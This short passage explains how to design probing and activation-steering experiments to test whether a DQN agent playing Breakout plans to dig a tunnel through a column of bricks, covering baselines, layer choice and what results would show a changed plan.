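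For a DQN, the probe should predict a brick hit that the agent's actions have not yet determined. While the ball is still falling, for example, the probe could predict which column the ball will hit after the next return, since this depends on how the agent moves the paddle. The agent must also vary its aim, because if it always hits the left-hand column, a probe that always predicts "left" will always be right. Good comparisons would be a probe that receives only the positions of the ball, paddle and bricks, and one trained on the same network with random weights.

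It matters which layer the researcher changes. The Q-values are weighted sums of the activity in the last hidden layer, so adding a fixed vector there shifts each action's Q-value by the same amount on every screen. This might make the agent go left more often, but it couldn't show that the agent was following a different plan. A change in the last convolutional layer would be more informative, because later layers combine it with the rest of the picture. The researcher would have to repeat the change at every decision, since the DQN has no memory to preserve it.

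If the agent had a plan to dig a tunnel through the left-hand column of bricks, replacing that plan with one for the right-hand column should make the paddle hit the ball at a different point and send it right. This should happen from many ball positions and over several returns. If the agent just moved right and missed the ball, the change would have affected its choice of action but not a plan to dig a tunnel.
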